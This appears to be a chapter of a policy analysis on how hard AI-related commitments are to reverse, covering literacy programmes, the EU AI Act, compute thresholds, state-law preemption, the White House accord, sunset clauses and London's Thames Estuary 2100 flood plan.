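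Ministers often present literacy as protection against losing a job to AI. The nearest evidence comes from programmes that retrain workers for new occupations, and Jacobs (2025), in *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*, finds it mixed at best. Three American studies compared people who took part with similar people who did not:

- A randomised trial of a federal programme between 1987 and 1992 found no statistically significant improvement in employment or earnings.
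- A later randomised trial found that one-to-one job counselling helped, but that training had no positive effect within 30 months.
- Workers who joined a programme known as TAA after losing their jobs were still slightly behind similar workers four years later, in both employment and pay.

Measuring a programme's effect requires a comparison group. In 2023, 70 per cent of people who had left the main federal programmes were in work six months and a year later. If 68 per cent of similar people had found work without any training, the programmes would have helped only two in every hundred participants find work.

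Other evidence is more encouraging. Jacobs calls the results of private programmes that train people for a particular industry overwhelmingly positive, though he doubts they would hold on a larger scale. Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* (2025) reports that Karen Ni and colleagues found benefits for displaced workers even in occupations at risk of automation.

An AI literacy course is much shorter than retraining, so these results are weak evidence of whether it teaches people to use AI well. They are stronger evidence against promoting it as a defence against unemployment. *(404) Job Not Found* (Oduro and Akanegbu, 2026) points out that workers who take AI courses to help them get hired often end up in short-term, badly paid work. If AI progresses quickly, a government that has relied on literacy courses could find that it has neglected income support.

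### Pupils who lose by waiting

Students will use AI even if schools wait for better evidence. Before Estonia began its programme, a poll found that more than 90 per cent of its high-school students were using chatbots for schoolwork. The realistic baseline for judging a programme is therefore unguided use, in which some families pay for better tools and others rely on free ones. Zach Justus, who trains faculty at one of CSU's universities, told NPR that without a system-wide licence, "you're just systematically advantaging students with more financial resources".

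This is a strong reason to teach people to judge AI output now, especially those about to leave education. A seventeen-year-old who waits two years for a course will probably never take it at school, while a six-year-old has more than a decade of school left. Students therefore lose much less if elementary schools hold off, as Weingarten advises, than they would if high schools did.

The case for buying everyone a licence is weaker, because access alone does not ensure that people use the tool or learn from it. About 47 per cent of CSU's students and staff had activated their accounts by September 2026 (Torres, *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract*, 2026). In the earlier survey, only about a quarter of the students who used ChatGPT used the university's version, and most used the free one. By April 2026, only about 3,300 students, or 0.7 per cent, had completed the voluntary training (Piedmont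 Exedra, *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI*, 2026). Single action bias, in which taking a first step reduces the pressure to take a second, would produce the same pattern, though students may simply have been too busy.

CSU could instead buy accounts only for students who can't afford them, but it might not save much. At the $144 per account that UC Davis pays, $13 million would buy about 90,000 accounts. About 250,000 people at CSU have activated theirs, based on EdSource's (2026) figures for students and staff. The comparison is rough because UC Davis may get different features, but CSU seems to have got a good price for access. It has done much less to help students use the accounts well. A California bill introduced in February 2026 would require CSU to offer training on any AI product it deploys.

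A free chatbot is no use to a pupil without a reliable internet connection. Oduro and Akanegbu note that the Trump administration has promoted AI literacy while ending funds meant to close the digital divide. For the poorest pupils, broadband may be a better first purchase than a premium chatbot licence, and it is useful whichever AI company does well.

### Legal duties and certificates

The European Union has made AI literacy a legal duty and has already revised it. From 2 February 2025, Article 4 of its AI Act required organisations that supply or use AI systems to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among relevant staff. The European Commission announced a proposal to revise the rules on 19 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including organisational requirement entered into force* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation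 (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) followed on 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. Organisations must now take measures to "support the development" of literacy but need not guarantee that each person reaches a particular level.

The EU softened a binding duty within about eight months of the first proposal, which is good evidence that a legislature can revise such a rule but weaker evidence that it could abolish one. *EU AI Act* (2026), from the German AI course platform KI-Campus, welcomes the survival of Article 4. Training providers gain from a duty to train people, so they would have good reason to resist its repeal.

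Employers cannot recover what they spent under the earlier wording, so a duty that lawmakers can easily revise can still be expensive for those who complied early. Regulators can reduce that risk by stating at the start which measures satisfy the duty.

Certificates may be harder to revise than the duty, because they belong to the people who earned them. Britain aims to train 10 million workers in AI by 2030, in partnership with companies including Google, Microsoft and IBM. People who complete approved courses earn a government-backed digital badge. Suppose all 10 million earn one and AI then changes so much that each needs a two-hour refresher. If an hour of work is worth £20, the update would cost £400 million in working time. The government could leave the old badge in place, but employers would be relying on proof of outdated skills.

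Interface advises the EU not to introduce certificates until researchers have a reliable way to measure AI literacy, because certificates could become a box-ticking exercise and encourage untested courses. Waiting has a disadvantage here too, since workers benefit from proof of their skills that a new employer will recognise. A plain record of the course, its date and the skills it tested would give them some of that benefit, and an employer in 2030 could judge how much of the training still applied.

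## Judging new regulators, legal thresholds and voluntary commitments

A new agency or reporting rule costs far less to set up than a data centre, but it may last for decades or disappear after one election. How long it lasts depends largely on who would gain enough from it to resist later changes. These might be the companies it covers, the auditors who check those companies, or the agency's own staff.

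### Building the ability to regulate before using it

Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, make the strongest case for a safe institutional step. In a strategy they call "radical optionality", governments would avoid heavy rules for now while quickly building the expertise, information and legal powers to regulate well later. The case rests on four assumptions:

- Within ten years, somebody may well develop "transformative" AI, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
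- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks they will bring or how best to manage them.
- A technology with both civilian and major military uses will need some government oversight.
- Institutions take years to build, because governments have to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and draft lawful powers.

Under the last assumption, uncertainty is a reason to start now. Suppose a capable AI office takes four years to build and costs $100 million a year. If it becomes clear at the start of year five that new rules are urgent, a government that began in year one can act immediately, while one that begins then will not be ready until the end of year eight. If the need never arises, the government that began early will have wasted $400 million by year five.

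Winter and Bullock would begin by requiring companies to share information. Under a reporting duty, companies tell an agency in confidence about their safety tests and how they protect a model from theft. Under a transparency duty, they publish less sensitive information. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that, by Winter and Bullock's estimate, would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The companies asked for changes but did not object to the basic idea.

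Whistleblower protection would cover employees who report dangers even when no law has been broken. California protects AI employees who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job includes assessing or managing such risks. An engineer with other duties who noticed that a model could break into hospital computers might have no protection, because releasing such a model may be legal. A bipartisan bill in the US Senate would protect anyone who told the government about a "substantial and specific" danger. Such a law might encourage a few baseless lawsuits, but a legislature could amend it without making any investment worthless.

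These measures nearly meet the loose definition of no-regrets. Winter and Bullock admit that most of them would be redundant if AI progress levelled off, in which case the government would regret the money. They still want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital", because they think even a 5 per cent chance of helping would be worth the expense. That reasoning would justify almost any measure, so it can't help a minister choose between them. It also ignores what else governments could do with the money and staff. If the AI office recruits the engineers who test medical devices, patients are harmed in a way that its budget doesn't show.

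### Would a regulator with a hammer find nails?

Libertarian critics object that an agency with more capacity to regulate may imagine problems that justify using it. Bullock (2026) reports this objection and concedes that he can't promise nobody will abuse the new powers. He replies that keeping an agency weak does not prevent regulation. If AI progress alarmed the public, politicians would demand action anyway, and officials who knew little about the technology would write cruder rules. Companies might therefore prefer a government that could act precisely.

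Winter and Bullock also argue that powers to collect information, hire experts and test models are not easily abused, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They leave out wider emergency powers because governments can misuse them. Their example is a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War. They think the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation.

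This reply works well for a reporting duty but less well for an agency that can stop a company from releasing a model. It also overlooks that an office that studies dangers will find it easier to defend its budget if it keeps finding them, even if nobody abuses any power. Ministers could reduce this pressure by keeping the office that tests models separate from the one that decides what to do about the results.

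Governments also find it harder than companies to drop procedures that no longer make sense, because taxpayers, unlike customers, can't switch to a competitor. Winter and Bullock agree that regulatory regimes are "much stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect". This is a reason to hire knowledgeable people now and put off detailed rules until officials know what the rules need to cover.

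But expertise can also become hard to remove once it is housed in a department with managers and a budget. Winter and Bullock suggest a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. A reserve would be easier to disband than a department, but its members would probably work for the companies they might have to judge, so a government would still need some permanent experts.

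### Rules that start at a fixed amount of compute

Many AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, which a developer can estimate before training begins. Compute is counted in floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set its main reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

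A common rule of thumb is that training compute is roughly six times the number of adjustable values in the model times the number of word fragments in its training data. For a model with 400 billion values and 15 trillion fragments, the estimate is 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above the European threshold but would have been below the American one.

A fixed threshold goes out of date as developers learn to do more with less compute. Suppose better methods each year cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third of what it was the year before. The models in the table are all equally capable, and so equally dangerous.

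| Year of training | Compute needed | Above the EU threshold? | Above the US threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| In one year | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| In two years | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| In three years | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

The threshold can also start to cover the wrong companies. If a dollar buys 40 per cent more compute each year, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $19 million in five years. Small companies could then cross the threshold with models that are far behind the best. Some models also gain much of their ability from extra compute used while answering a question, which a threshold based on training does not count.

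A threshold based on money has the same weakness. Winter and Bullock describe a Californian bill, SB 1047, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The legislature passed it in the summer of 2024, but the governor vetoed it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its underlying model. That figure leaves out earlier research and failed attempts, but the bill's limit would still have needed revising within months.

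Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models a law covers, because an agency can update a threshold much faster than a legislature can pass a bill, but companies and voters would have less control over the result. An earlier version of SB 1047 left the definition to regulators, and lawmakers probably added the $100 million threshold to reassure start-ups that the law would not apply to them.

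The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without a new law, and can apply the same rules to a model that falls below it. Other parts of the Act are harder to change. It regulates individual models rather than the companies that make them, and it is not entirely clear when a modified model counts as a new one. Officials could therefore update the threshold fairly quickly and still face years of argument about what should count toward it.

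Companies just below a threshold have a good reason to oppose lowering it. Those well above it may want it lowered, because they have already hired compliance staff and the same rules would burden smaller competitors more. How much this matters depends on what companies must do once they cross the threshold. If they only have to send a report, a badly chosen threshold creates some unnecessary paperwork or misses some information. Many more people will fight over a threshold for needing a licence, because it can determine which companies survive.

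### Federal law that overrides state law

Some American lawmakers want federal law to override, or "preempt", state AI laws so that companies face one set of rules. If each of the 50 states required its own annual safety report costing $200,000, a developer would spend $10 million a year, which a trillion-dollar company could easily afford but a start-up could not. Winter and Bullock accept that the federal government should eventually take the lead, but call the burden from conflicting state laws almost purely hypothetical so far.

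On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The original version would have lasted ten years. A later version would have lasted five years, exempted some laws and applied only to states that accepted certain federal broadband money. Neither version would have replaced the state laws with federal AI rules.

The ban would have been hard to undo because Congress passes so few laws, only 27 in 2023 by Winter and Bullock's count. To let states regulate again, Congress would have had to pass another law, probably against opposition from companies that had grown used to having no rules. Winter and Bullock argue that Congress should first choose a federal approach to a particular problem, even if that approach is to deregulate, and override only the state laws that conflict with it. They say the United States has always handled new technologies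 this way.

Techdirt's opinion article *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) argues that President Trump's executive order on state AI laws could not block them by itself. An order would be easier for the next president to reverse than an act of Congress, but that also means it gives companies less certainty.

Later proposals combine preemption of state laws with new federal requirements for AI developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, while states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Stan (2026),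 in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a Senate draft from September 2026 went further. It would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

The House draft is easier to undo than the ten-year ban because its override of state law ends unless Congress renews it. But the boundary between federal and state powers could still cause disputes. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* defines AI broadly enough to include any artificial system that learns from data and improves. If a state required bias tests before a company sold a hiring tool, a court might have to decide whether the law targeted the tool's development or its use.

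Overriding state laws also removes a source of evidence. If one state requires outside audits and another requires only published safety plans, Congress can compare the results before it chooses a national rule. But each state law also creates officials, consultants and campaigners who may resist when Congress acts. A narrow override that comes with a federal rule deals with both problems better than a blanket ban on state laws or an indefinite wait.

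### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump called "morally binding". It sets out four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

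The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed to some in December. By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the controls should stop models from entering digital or technical systems in unexpected ways, and that each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance, also by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

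A company that left the accord would suffer little beyond embarrassment, so the accord binds its signatories very weakly. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the signatories can define the scope and scale of their own oversight. For example, a company's safety plan might not include a test of whether its model can break into outside systems. An auditor hired to check whether the company followed its plan could then truthfully report full compliance, and the public would learn nothing about that danger.

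The accord could still create lock-in if it became the model for a law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. By the time a law was written, the auditors would have hired staff and built their methods around the companies' own plans, and might oppose a law that made them start again. They would also depend on the companies for their fees. A legislature could avoid much of this by deciding what audits must cover and having someone other than the company choose and dismiss the auditor.

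A pact can also make passing a law seem less urgent. Basu reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks treated it as mission accomplished. If more politicians share Sacks's view, the accord will produce what Preston and colleagues call single action bias. The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 were an earlier stopgap that had to last. They were to apply until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and Tech Policy Press' *How tech companies can make recent AI commitments count* warned at the time that American legislation might be a long time coming.

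The accord is probably better than no agreement, since safety teams and outside auditors may find real faults. It looks weaker when compared with a short law that requires companies to publish what their auditors examined. Winter and Bullock also point out that a group of companies can't force a competitor to follow its standards. Two leading proposals for private regulation of AI therefore rely on a capable government office to license the private regulators or revoke their licences.

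People outside government also need to see how such an office works, because they can't judge how hard a framework would be to change if they can't read it. In September 2026, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* asked the administration to release its framework for reviewing advanced models so that Congress and the public could oversee the reviewers.

### One international body for AI

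Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, use the history of other international regimes to ask whether the world needs a single organisation for AI. The arguments for one include efficiency and political power. A government could send its few AI experts to one set of meetings instead of ten, and a single body could stop countries from taking each dispute to the forum that suits them best. The main argument against it is that it may be slow and brittle. They conclude that a well-designed body covering a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in an inadequate one "may pose a fate worse than fragmentation".

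Large memberships slow decisions down. The first round of talks under the postwar world trade agreement, in 1947, involved about twenty countries and took less than a year. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986 with many more countries and subjects, took over seven years. If every member of an AI organisation has to approve a rule change, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of agreeing, the change has a 36 per cent chance of passing with 20 members and 8 per cent with 50. In practice governments bargain and follow their allies, so the real odds may be better, but one determined opponent can still stop the change.

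Some members also gain lasting power to protect their position. The United Nations Security Council has had the same five permanent seats since 1945, and no amendment to the UN Charter can take effect unless all five of those members ratify it. If the founders of an AI organisation gave similar seats to the countries that lead in AI today, those countries could block any attempt to remove the seats, even after others had taken the lead.

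International agreements can be more flexible than this. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets a two-thirds majority tighten the timetable for chemicals already on its list, and the change binds all members without a new treaty. But the protocol dealt with a much narrower subject than AI, and scientists could measure the ozone layer to see whether the treaty was working.

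Companies may also gain a role in oversight. At a G7 meeting in 2026, AI executives proposed that governments share some oversight duties with them through a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer if governments and civil society join the process and the results are enforceable. The companies know the technology best, so excluding them would produce worse standards. But a company that helps write a standard can shape it around its own products, and will have a reason to defend it when a competitor finds a safer method.

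For now, the more easily reversible option is a set of smaller agreements, for example on reporting accidents or testing models. These may overlap and leave gaps, and Cihon, Maas and Kemp advise watching whether they become coordinated without central direction or prove inadequate. The main drawback is that if they prove inadequate, governments will have to start slow treaty talks late.

### Why some AI institutions are easy to undo

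The record so far does not look much like lock-in. Governments have cancelled, renamed or postponed many of the AI institutions and rules they created in 2023 and 2024.

| Institution or rule | Who could change it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden's AI order, 2023 | The president | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| US reporting rule for large models | The Commerce Department | Officials abandoned it while it was still a proposal |
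| US AI Safety Institute | The Commerce Department | It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 |
| UK AI Safety Institute | British ministers | It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with more focus on crime and national security |
| Colorado's AI law, 2024 | The state legislature and governor | They postponed it, then repealed it in 2026 |
| EU duties for high-risk AI systems | The European Parliament and member states | They moved the start from August 2026 to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in some products |

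Legal form explains part of this pattern. The reporting rule depended on an executive order, which a later president can cancel alone. It also relied on the Defense Production Act, which some conservatives thought did not authorise it. A statute takes longer to change, but Colorado's was repealed anyway. In *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, Sequeira (2026) reports that the repealed law was still at the centre of a federal campaign against state AI rules in July 2026.

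Timing also seems to matter. The EU postponed its high-risk duties before they applied, so few people had yet gained a protection they would miss. Campaign groups defended the Act, which survived, but they did not prevent the delay. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* describes their fear of losing what they had worked hard to win, and suggests that pressure from the Trump administration was behind the revision. By contrast, Virginia's tax exemption had been running for almost two decades when the state Senate tried to end it, and by then companies had built the world's largest data-centre market around it.

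Those two cases also differ in who gains. The exemption gives a few companies a great deal of money at the expense of millions of taxpayers. A safety rule usually burdens a few well-organised companies and slightly reduces risk for the whole public, so the companies have more reason to lobby against it than any citizen has to defend it.

A later American order came under this kind of pressure. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, although Newsday (2026) reports that participation is voluntary. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that he delayed signing it after industry objected. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, treats the order and a national security memorandum issued four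 days later as signs of a more cautious approach.

The two safety institutes lasted better than the order because their tests of advanced models help officials concerned with national security as well as those concerned with safety in general. Winter and Bullock report that Britain's institute has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, CAISI, and that recruiting researchers from leading AI companies was an official measure of the British institute's performance under both Conservative and Labour governments. When the British institute's purpose changed, it still had experts who could test models. CAISI has less protection, and Winter and Bullock want Congress to write it into law and fund it properly.

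Fragile policies can also waste money and time. In the earlier example of an AI office that takes four years to build, suppose a new government closes it after two years and another reopens it at the start of year five. If the original staff have left, the country will have spent $200 million and still not be ready until the end of year eight. The American government revived its interest in reviewing models 17 months after abandoning the previous approach. Officials could have spent that time learning from companies' reports.

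These early reversals don't prove that AI institutions will stay easy to change. Most of these institutions are only a few years old, and lock-in can take decades. Rivals to the QWERTY keyboard were still on sale twenty years after Remington began making typewriters. The Regulatory Review argues that governments tend to prefer stability to revision, so rules usually persist even when new evidence suggests changing them. This matters because early rules can target the wrong risk. When railways were new, the authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the greater danger of exploding boilers. If they had set up a safety office to measure oxygen in carriages, ten years later it would have had trained staff, instruments and a budget to defend.

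Analysts should look hardest for lock-in in measures that give well-organised companies something they want, such as a broad override of state laws or audits whose scope the companies set. A reporting duty or testing office is more likely to disappear before anyone needs it. Its backers should be able to name the law, the budget and the regular users that would keep it going under a minister who disliked it.

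## Writing commitments that can be undone

A measure that fails the test may only need different terms. The last step is to find the clauses that would make it hard to undo, rewrite them, and check that the new version is still worth having. Each of the usual tools for doing this has a drawback and a typical way of failing.

### Do sunset clauses end anything?

A sunset clause ends a law, budget or contract on a set date unless somebody renews it. This means the people who want to keep a measure have to win a vote, rather than the people who want to stop it, as is normally the case.

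The second group often wins, as American tax breaks show. Congress created a temporary tax credit for company research in 1981, extended it more than a dozen times and made it permanent in 2015. The income-tax cuts of 2001 were due to end after 2010, but Congress extended them for two years and then made most of them permanent. In 2025 it also made most of the 2017 personal tax cuts permanent. Britain's income tax has technically been temporary since 1842, and Parliament still renews it every year.

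The expiry dates in the 2001 and 2017 laws were also meant to make the tax cuts easier to pass and look cheaper, whether or not their sponsors expected them to end. Senate rules make it hard for a simple majority to pass a budget bill that adds to the deficit in later decades.

Some temporary laws do expire. The federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons lapsed in 2004 after ten years, and the law providing for independent counsels to investigate senior officials lapsed in 1999. Neither had defenders as well organised as those of a tax cut. A few famous cases are not a fair sample, but they suggest that sunset clauses work worst on measures with well-organised defenders, where they are most needed.

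A forced review can help make a commitment easier to undo. In Texas, most state agencies close on a set date, usually after 12 years, unless the legislature renews them. A commission first examines each agency and holds public hearings. It has its own staff, so legislators don't have to rely on each agency's account of itself. Since 1977 the state has abolished about 40 agencies and merged about 50 more, many of them small boards. Most agencies survive their review, though often with changes. This doesn't show that the system fails, since a useful agency ought to pass.

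A sunset clause also needs protection against early renewal. Twelve years before Virginia's data-centre tax exemption was due to expire, lawmakers offered to extend it for the largest investors. A law could allow an extension only in the final 18 months and only after an independent review. It could also require a separate vote, so that nobody can attach the renewal to a popular budget bill. A later legislature could repeal those conditions, but it would have to do so openly.

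Short deadlines can also do harm. Congress let a tax credit for wind power lapse at the end of 1999, 2001 and 2003, and each time new installations fell by more than 70 per cent the following year. Developers rushed to finish before the deadline and then waited for the credit to return. The government still paid for the credit in most years, but the industry could not rely on it when planning.

### Spending in stages and getting money back

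Staged spending releases each payment only after a result. This takes time, and a small first stage may not show whether the full project would work. Staged spending fails when officials choose the test after seeing the results. Suppose an AI assistant that does nothing for pupils has a 10 per cent chance of passing any one test by luck. If the ministry runs five unrelated tests and accepts a pass on any of them, the assistant's chance of passing rises to 41 per cent. The ministry can avoid this by choosing one main measure and a pass mark before the first payment.

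A repayment clause requires a company to return a subsidy if it breaks its promises. For example, a firm that received $10 million to create 100 jobs but created only 60 might owe $4 million. Such clauses are hard to enforce because the firm may be bankrupt when the repayment is due, or may threaten to cut the 60 jobs if officials insist. Officials can avoid this problem by paying $100,000 as the firm creates each job, though a small company may need the money at the start.

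### Keeping a second supplier possible

Portable data lets a customer take its records to a competitor. The contract has to cover everything the customer would need to rebuild, including lesson plans and the settings of custom assistants, because a supplier could hand over pupils' names and marks and still leave teachers with years of work to redo. It also has to name a published format that other products can read. Moving one school each year as a drill is the cheapest way to find out whether this works.

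An open standard, which any company may use, goes further because suppliers build their products to fit it from the start. But the standard can become hard to change. No company owns George Stephenson's railway gauge, yet railways still can't easily replace it. Open standards therefore suit the exchange of records, which changes little from year to year, better than the design of AI assistants, where a detailed standard might block improvements.

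Using two suppliers at once gives a customer experience of both, but it usually means losing a bulk discount and training some staff twice. It may also protect against failure less than the customer expects, because two tutoring products from different companies can depend on the same AI model. If each product has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the chance that both fail that year is 1 per cent. If they fail only when a model they share fails, the chance is 10 per cent. A contract can require each supplier to disclose the model it uses and give notice before changing it.

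### Definitions that an agency can update

Legal scholars call the tendency of technology to change faster than law the "pacing problem". Winter and Bullock add that AI makes the problem worse, because a system may have abilities unknown to its developers. A law therefore needs a way to cover a model whose abilities become clear only after release.

The usual method is to put a rule's purpose in the law and let an agency set the details. Legislators who worry about giving away too much power could require the agency to review the definition every year and publish its reasons, and let the legislature overturn its decision. This is more useful than limiting how far the agency can move a number. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, an agency allowed to lower a threshold tenfold would reach its limit in just over two years. Keeping up for five years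 would take a 243-fold cut, and a limit that loose would hardly constrain the agency. Even with annual reviews, companies will have less certainty than under a fixed rule, and much of their lobbying will move from the legislature to the agency.

### Planning the switches in advance

A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that starts a particular action. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, set out a method for planning a whole series of triggers, which they illustrate with water management in the Rhine delta:

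1. List the actions that could meet the objective, including those that nobody needs yet.
2. Find the conditions under which each action would stop working, known as its tipping point. Its date depends on which future arrives, and an estimate such as "in about 50 years, at earliest 40 and at latest 60" is good enough.
3. Draw a map of the switches that remain open at each tipping point. It looks like a metro map, with actions as lines, switches as transfer stations and tipping points as the ends of lines.
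4. Choose signals to watch, and set a trigger for starting each switch.

In their example map, current policy begins to miss its targets after four years, and four actions could replace it. Actions A and D meet the targets for the next hundred years in every future. Action B lasts only about five years before planners need another. Action C lasts the full hundred years in every future but one, in which planners would have to switch to another action. A scorecard lists the costs and side effects of each route, so planners can judge whether to start with a cheap action if they may have to pay to switch later.

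A trigger must come early enough before the tipping point to leave time to prepare the next action. Suppose a flood barrier is expected to last about 50 years and its replacement takes 30 years to build. A planner who relies on that estimate will start building in year 20. If the barrier lasts only 40 years, the city will go ten years without adequate protection. Starting in year 10 avoids that gap, but the city may end up replacing a barrier that had 20 good years left.

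The method suits long-lived projects with a clear objective, but it would be too elaborate for a one-year software licence. Hallegatte and colleagues conclude that no single method is best for every investment.

### London's flood plan

Thames Estuary 2100 is a real plan of this kind, and it is old enough for us to check its promises against events. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published it with its partners in 2012. The agency's ten-year monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100*, calls the plan the first British strategy to make recommendations for tidal flooding across a range of possible climates.

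The plan centres on the Thames Barrier, a row of ten steel gates that rise to block storm surges from the North Sea. The barrier's tipping point depends on maintenance as well as sea level. The Environment Agency explains that if the gates are closed too often, engineers can't maintain them properly and the barrier becomes less reliable.

The agency has two ways to delay that point. Higher river walls upstream would let it leave the gates open during more high tides. It also plans to stop using the Barrier for smaller river floods from 2035, once west London has other protection. After that it has seven long-term options, including upgrading the Barrier, building a new one further east and storing floodwater.

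The first full update, in 2023, moved the deadline for higher walls upstream from 2065 to 2050 and the deadline for choosing a long-term option from 2050 to 2040, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The 2012 plan had favoured two options, but a new economic review found their costs and benefits much closer to those of the others, so the agency kept all of them open. Committing London to one of the two in 2012 would have ruled out the others before this review.

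The table compares the main promises with events up to late 2026. Most of the promises come from the Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)*.

| Promise | Date set | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Review the signals every five years | 2025 for the latest review | Reviews followed in 2016 and 2021, and a summary of the latest appeared in August 2026 |
| Update the whole plan at least every ten years | About 2022 | The agency published the update in April 2023 |
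| Produce a strategy for paying for the work | 2025 | A new barrier still had no agreed source of money in August 2026 |
| Reassess the options and plan how to secure land | 2030 | Not yet due |
| Choose a long-term option | 2040 | Not yet due, but possibly too late |
| Have that option working | 2070 | Officials reportedly expect to need it between 2050 and 2060 |

The Environment Agency has largely kept its promises to review the plan, though a little late. *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (Environment Agency, 2023), the plan's main web page, lists a summary of the latest signals review, added on 6 August 2026. The agency's promise about funding looks weaker. In 2026 its website still carried a promise of a funding strategy "by 2025". An old web page proves little by itself, but that August the agency also told the Financial Times that it was "exploring options" for funding.

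The same newspaper report cast doubt on the 2040 decision date. According to the Greenwich Wire (2026), the newspaper reported that senior officials had told ministers the Barrier might need replacing 20 years earlier than planned, because its gates were closing more often than expected. A replacement could take up to 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, puts earlier public estimates at £6 billion to £9 billion. The agency said publicly only that it was assessing its options.

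The 2040 date fits a 30-year project that has to be ready by 2070. If London needs the new barrier between 2050 and 2060, a project of that length should start between 2020 and 2030. Even if building took only 20 years, the latest safe decision date would be between 2030 and 2040. The agency's monitoring may have found the problem in time, but the agency has not updated the written decision date.

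Delays in one part of the plan also affect the others. Rosanes reports that some in the agency doubt the upstream walls are feasible, because so many landowners would have to take part. Without higher walls, the gates will have to close more often and may wear out sooner. The Barrier has closed more than 221 times since 1982, including 50 times in 2013–14 and an average of about four times a year otherwise. The Financial Times reported that closures could reach 50 every year by 2035.

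Keeping options open takes work too. A site for a new barrier is useless if somebody builds flats on it, so the agency plans to decide by 2030 how to secure the land while letting owners use it. Landowners lose some freedom to build, and keeping seven options open means preparing sites and cost estimates, most of which London will never use.

Haasnoot and colleagues quote an earlier argument that watching a single plan over time can't prove the method works without a competing plan to compare it with. We can't observe how London would have fared with a fixed plan made in 2012. Its record does show that regular reviews can bring a deadline forward, but it gives less reason to hope that anyone will pay for what a review recommends.

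### Signals for AI

AI officials have no signal as good as the tide levels that London's planners can measure. Three researchers wrote a new *Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers* for this kind of problem, with support from the Montreal AI institute Mila. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, an OECD blog post of 4 December 2026 that gives its authors' own views, describes the guide. The guide proposes that governments rely less on predicting how likely and how bad a harm will be, and do more to reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm spreads and preserve the capacity to adapt.

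A ministry could reduce vulnerability by making sure teachers can still teach without the tutoring assistant. It could limit the spread of harm by using different products in different schools, so that one faulty update does not reach every pupil. Portable records would help it adapt later. None of these steps requires a forecast of AI progress, but each costs money that a ministry confident in its forecast would save.

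The post also notes that AI systems' behaviour in controlled tests does not always predict their performance in actual use, so a trigger should rest on results in real schools as well as a supplier's test scores. Officials also have to check the trigger often. The share of firms in OECD countries using AI rose from 8.7 per cent in 2023 to 20.2 per cent in 2025, and most of a change like that could happen between reviews held every five years, as they are on the Thames.

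### Paying for the right to leave

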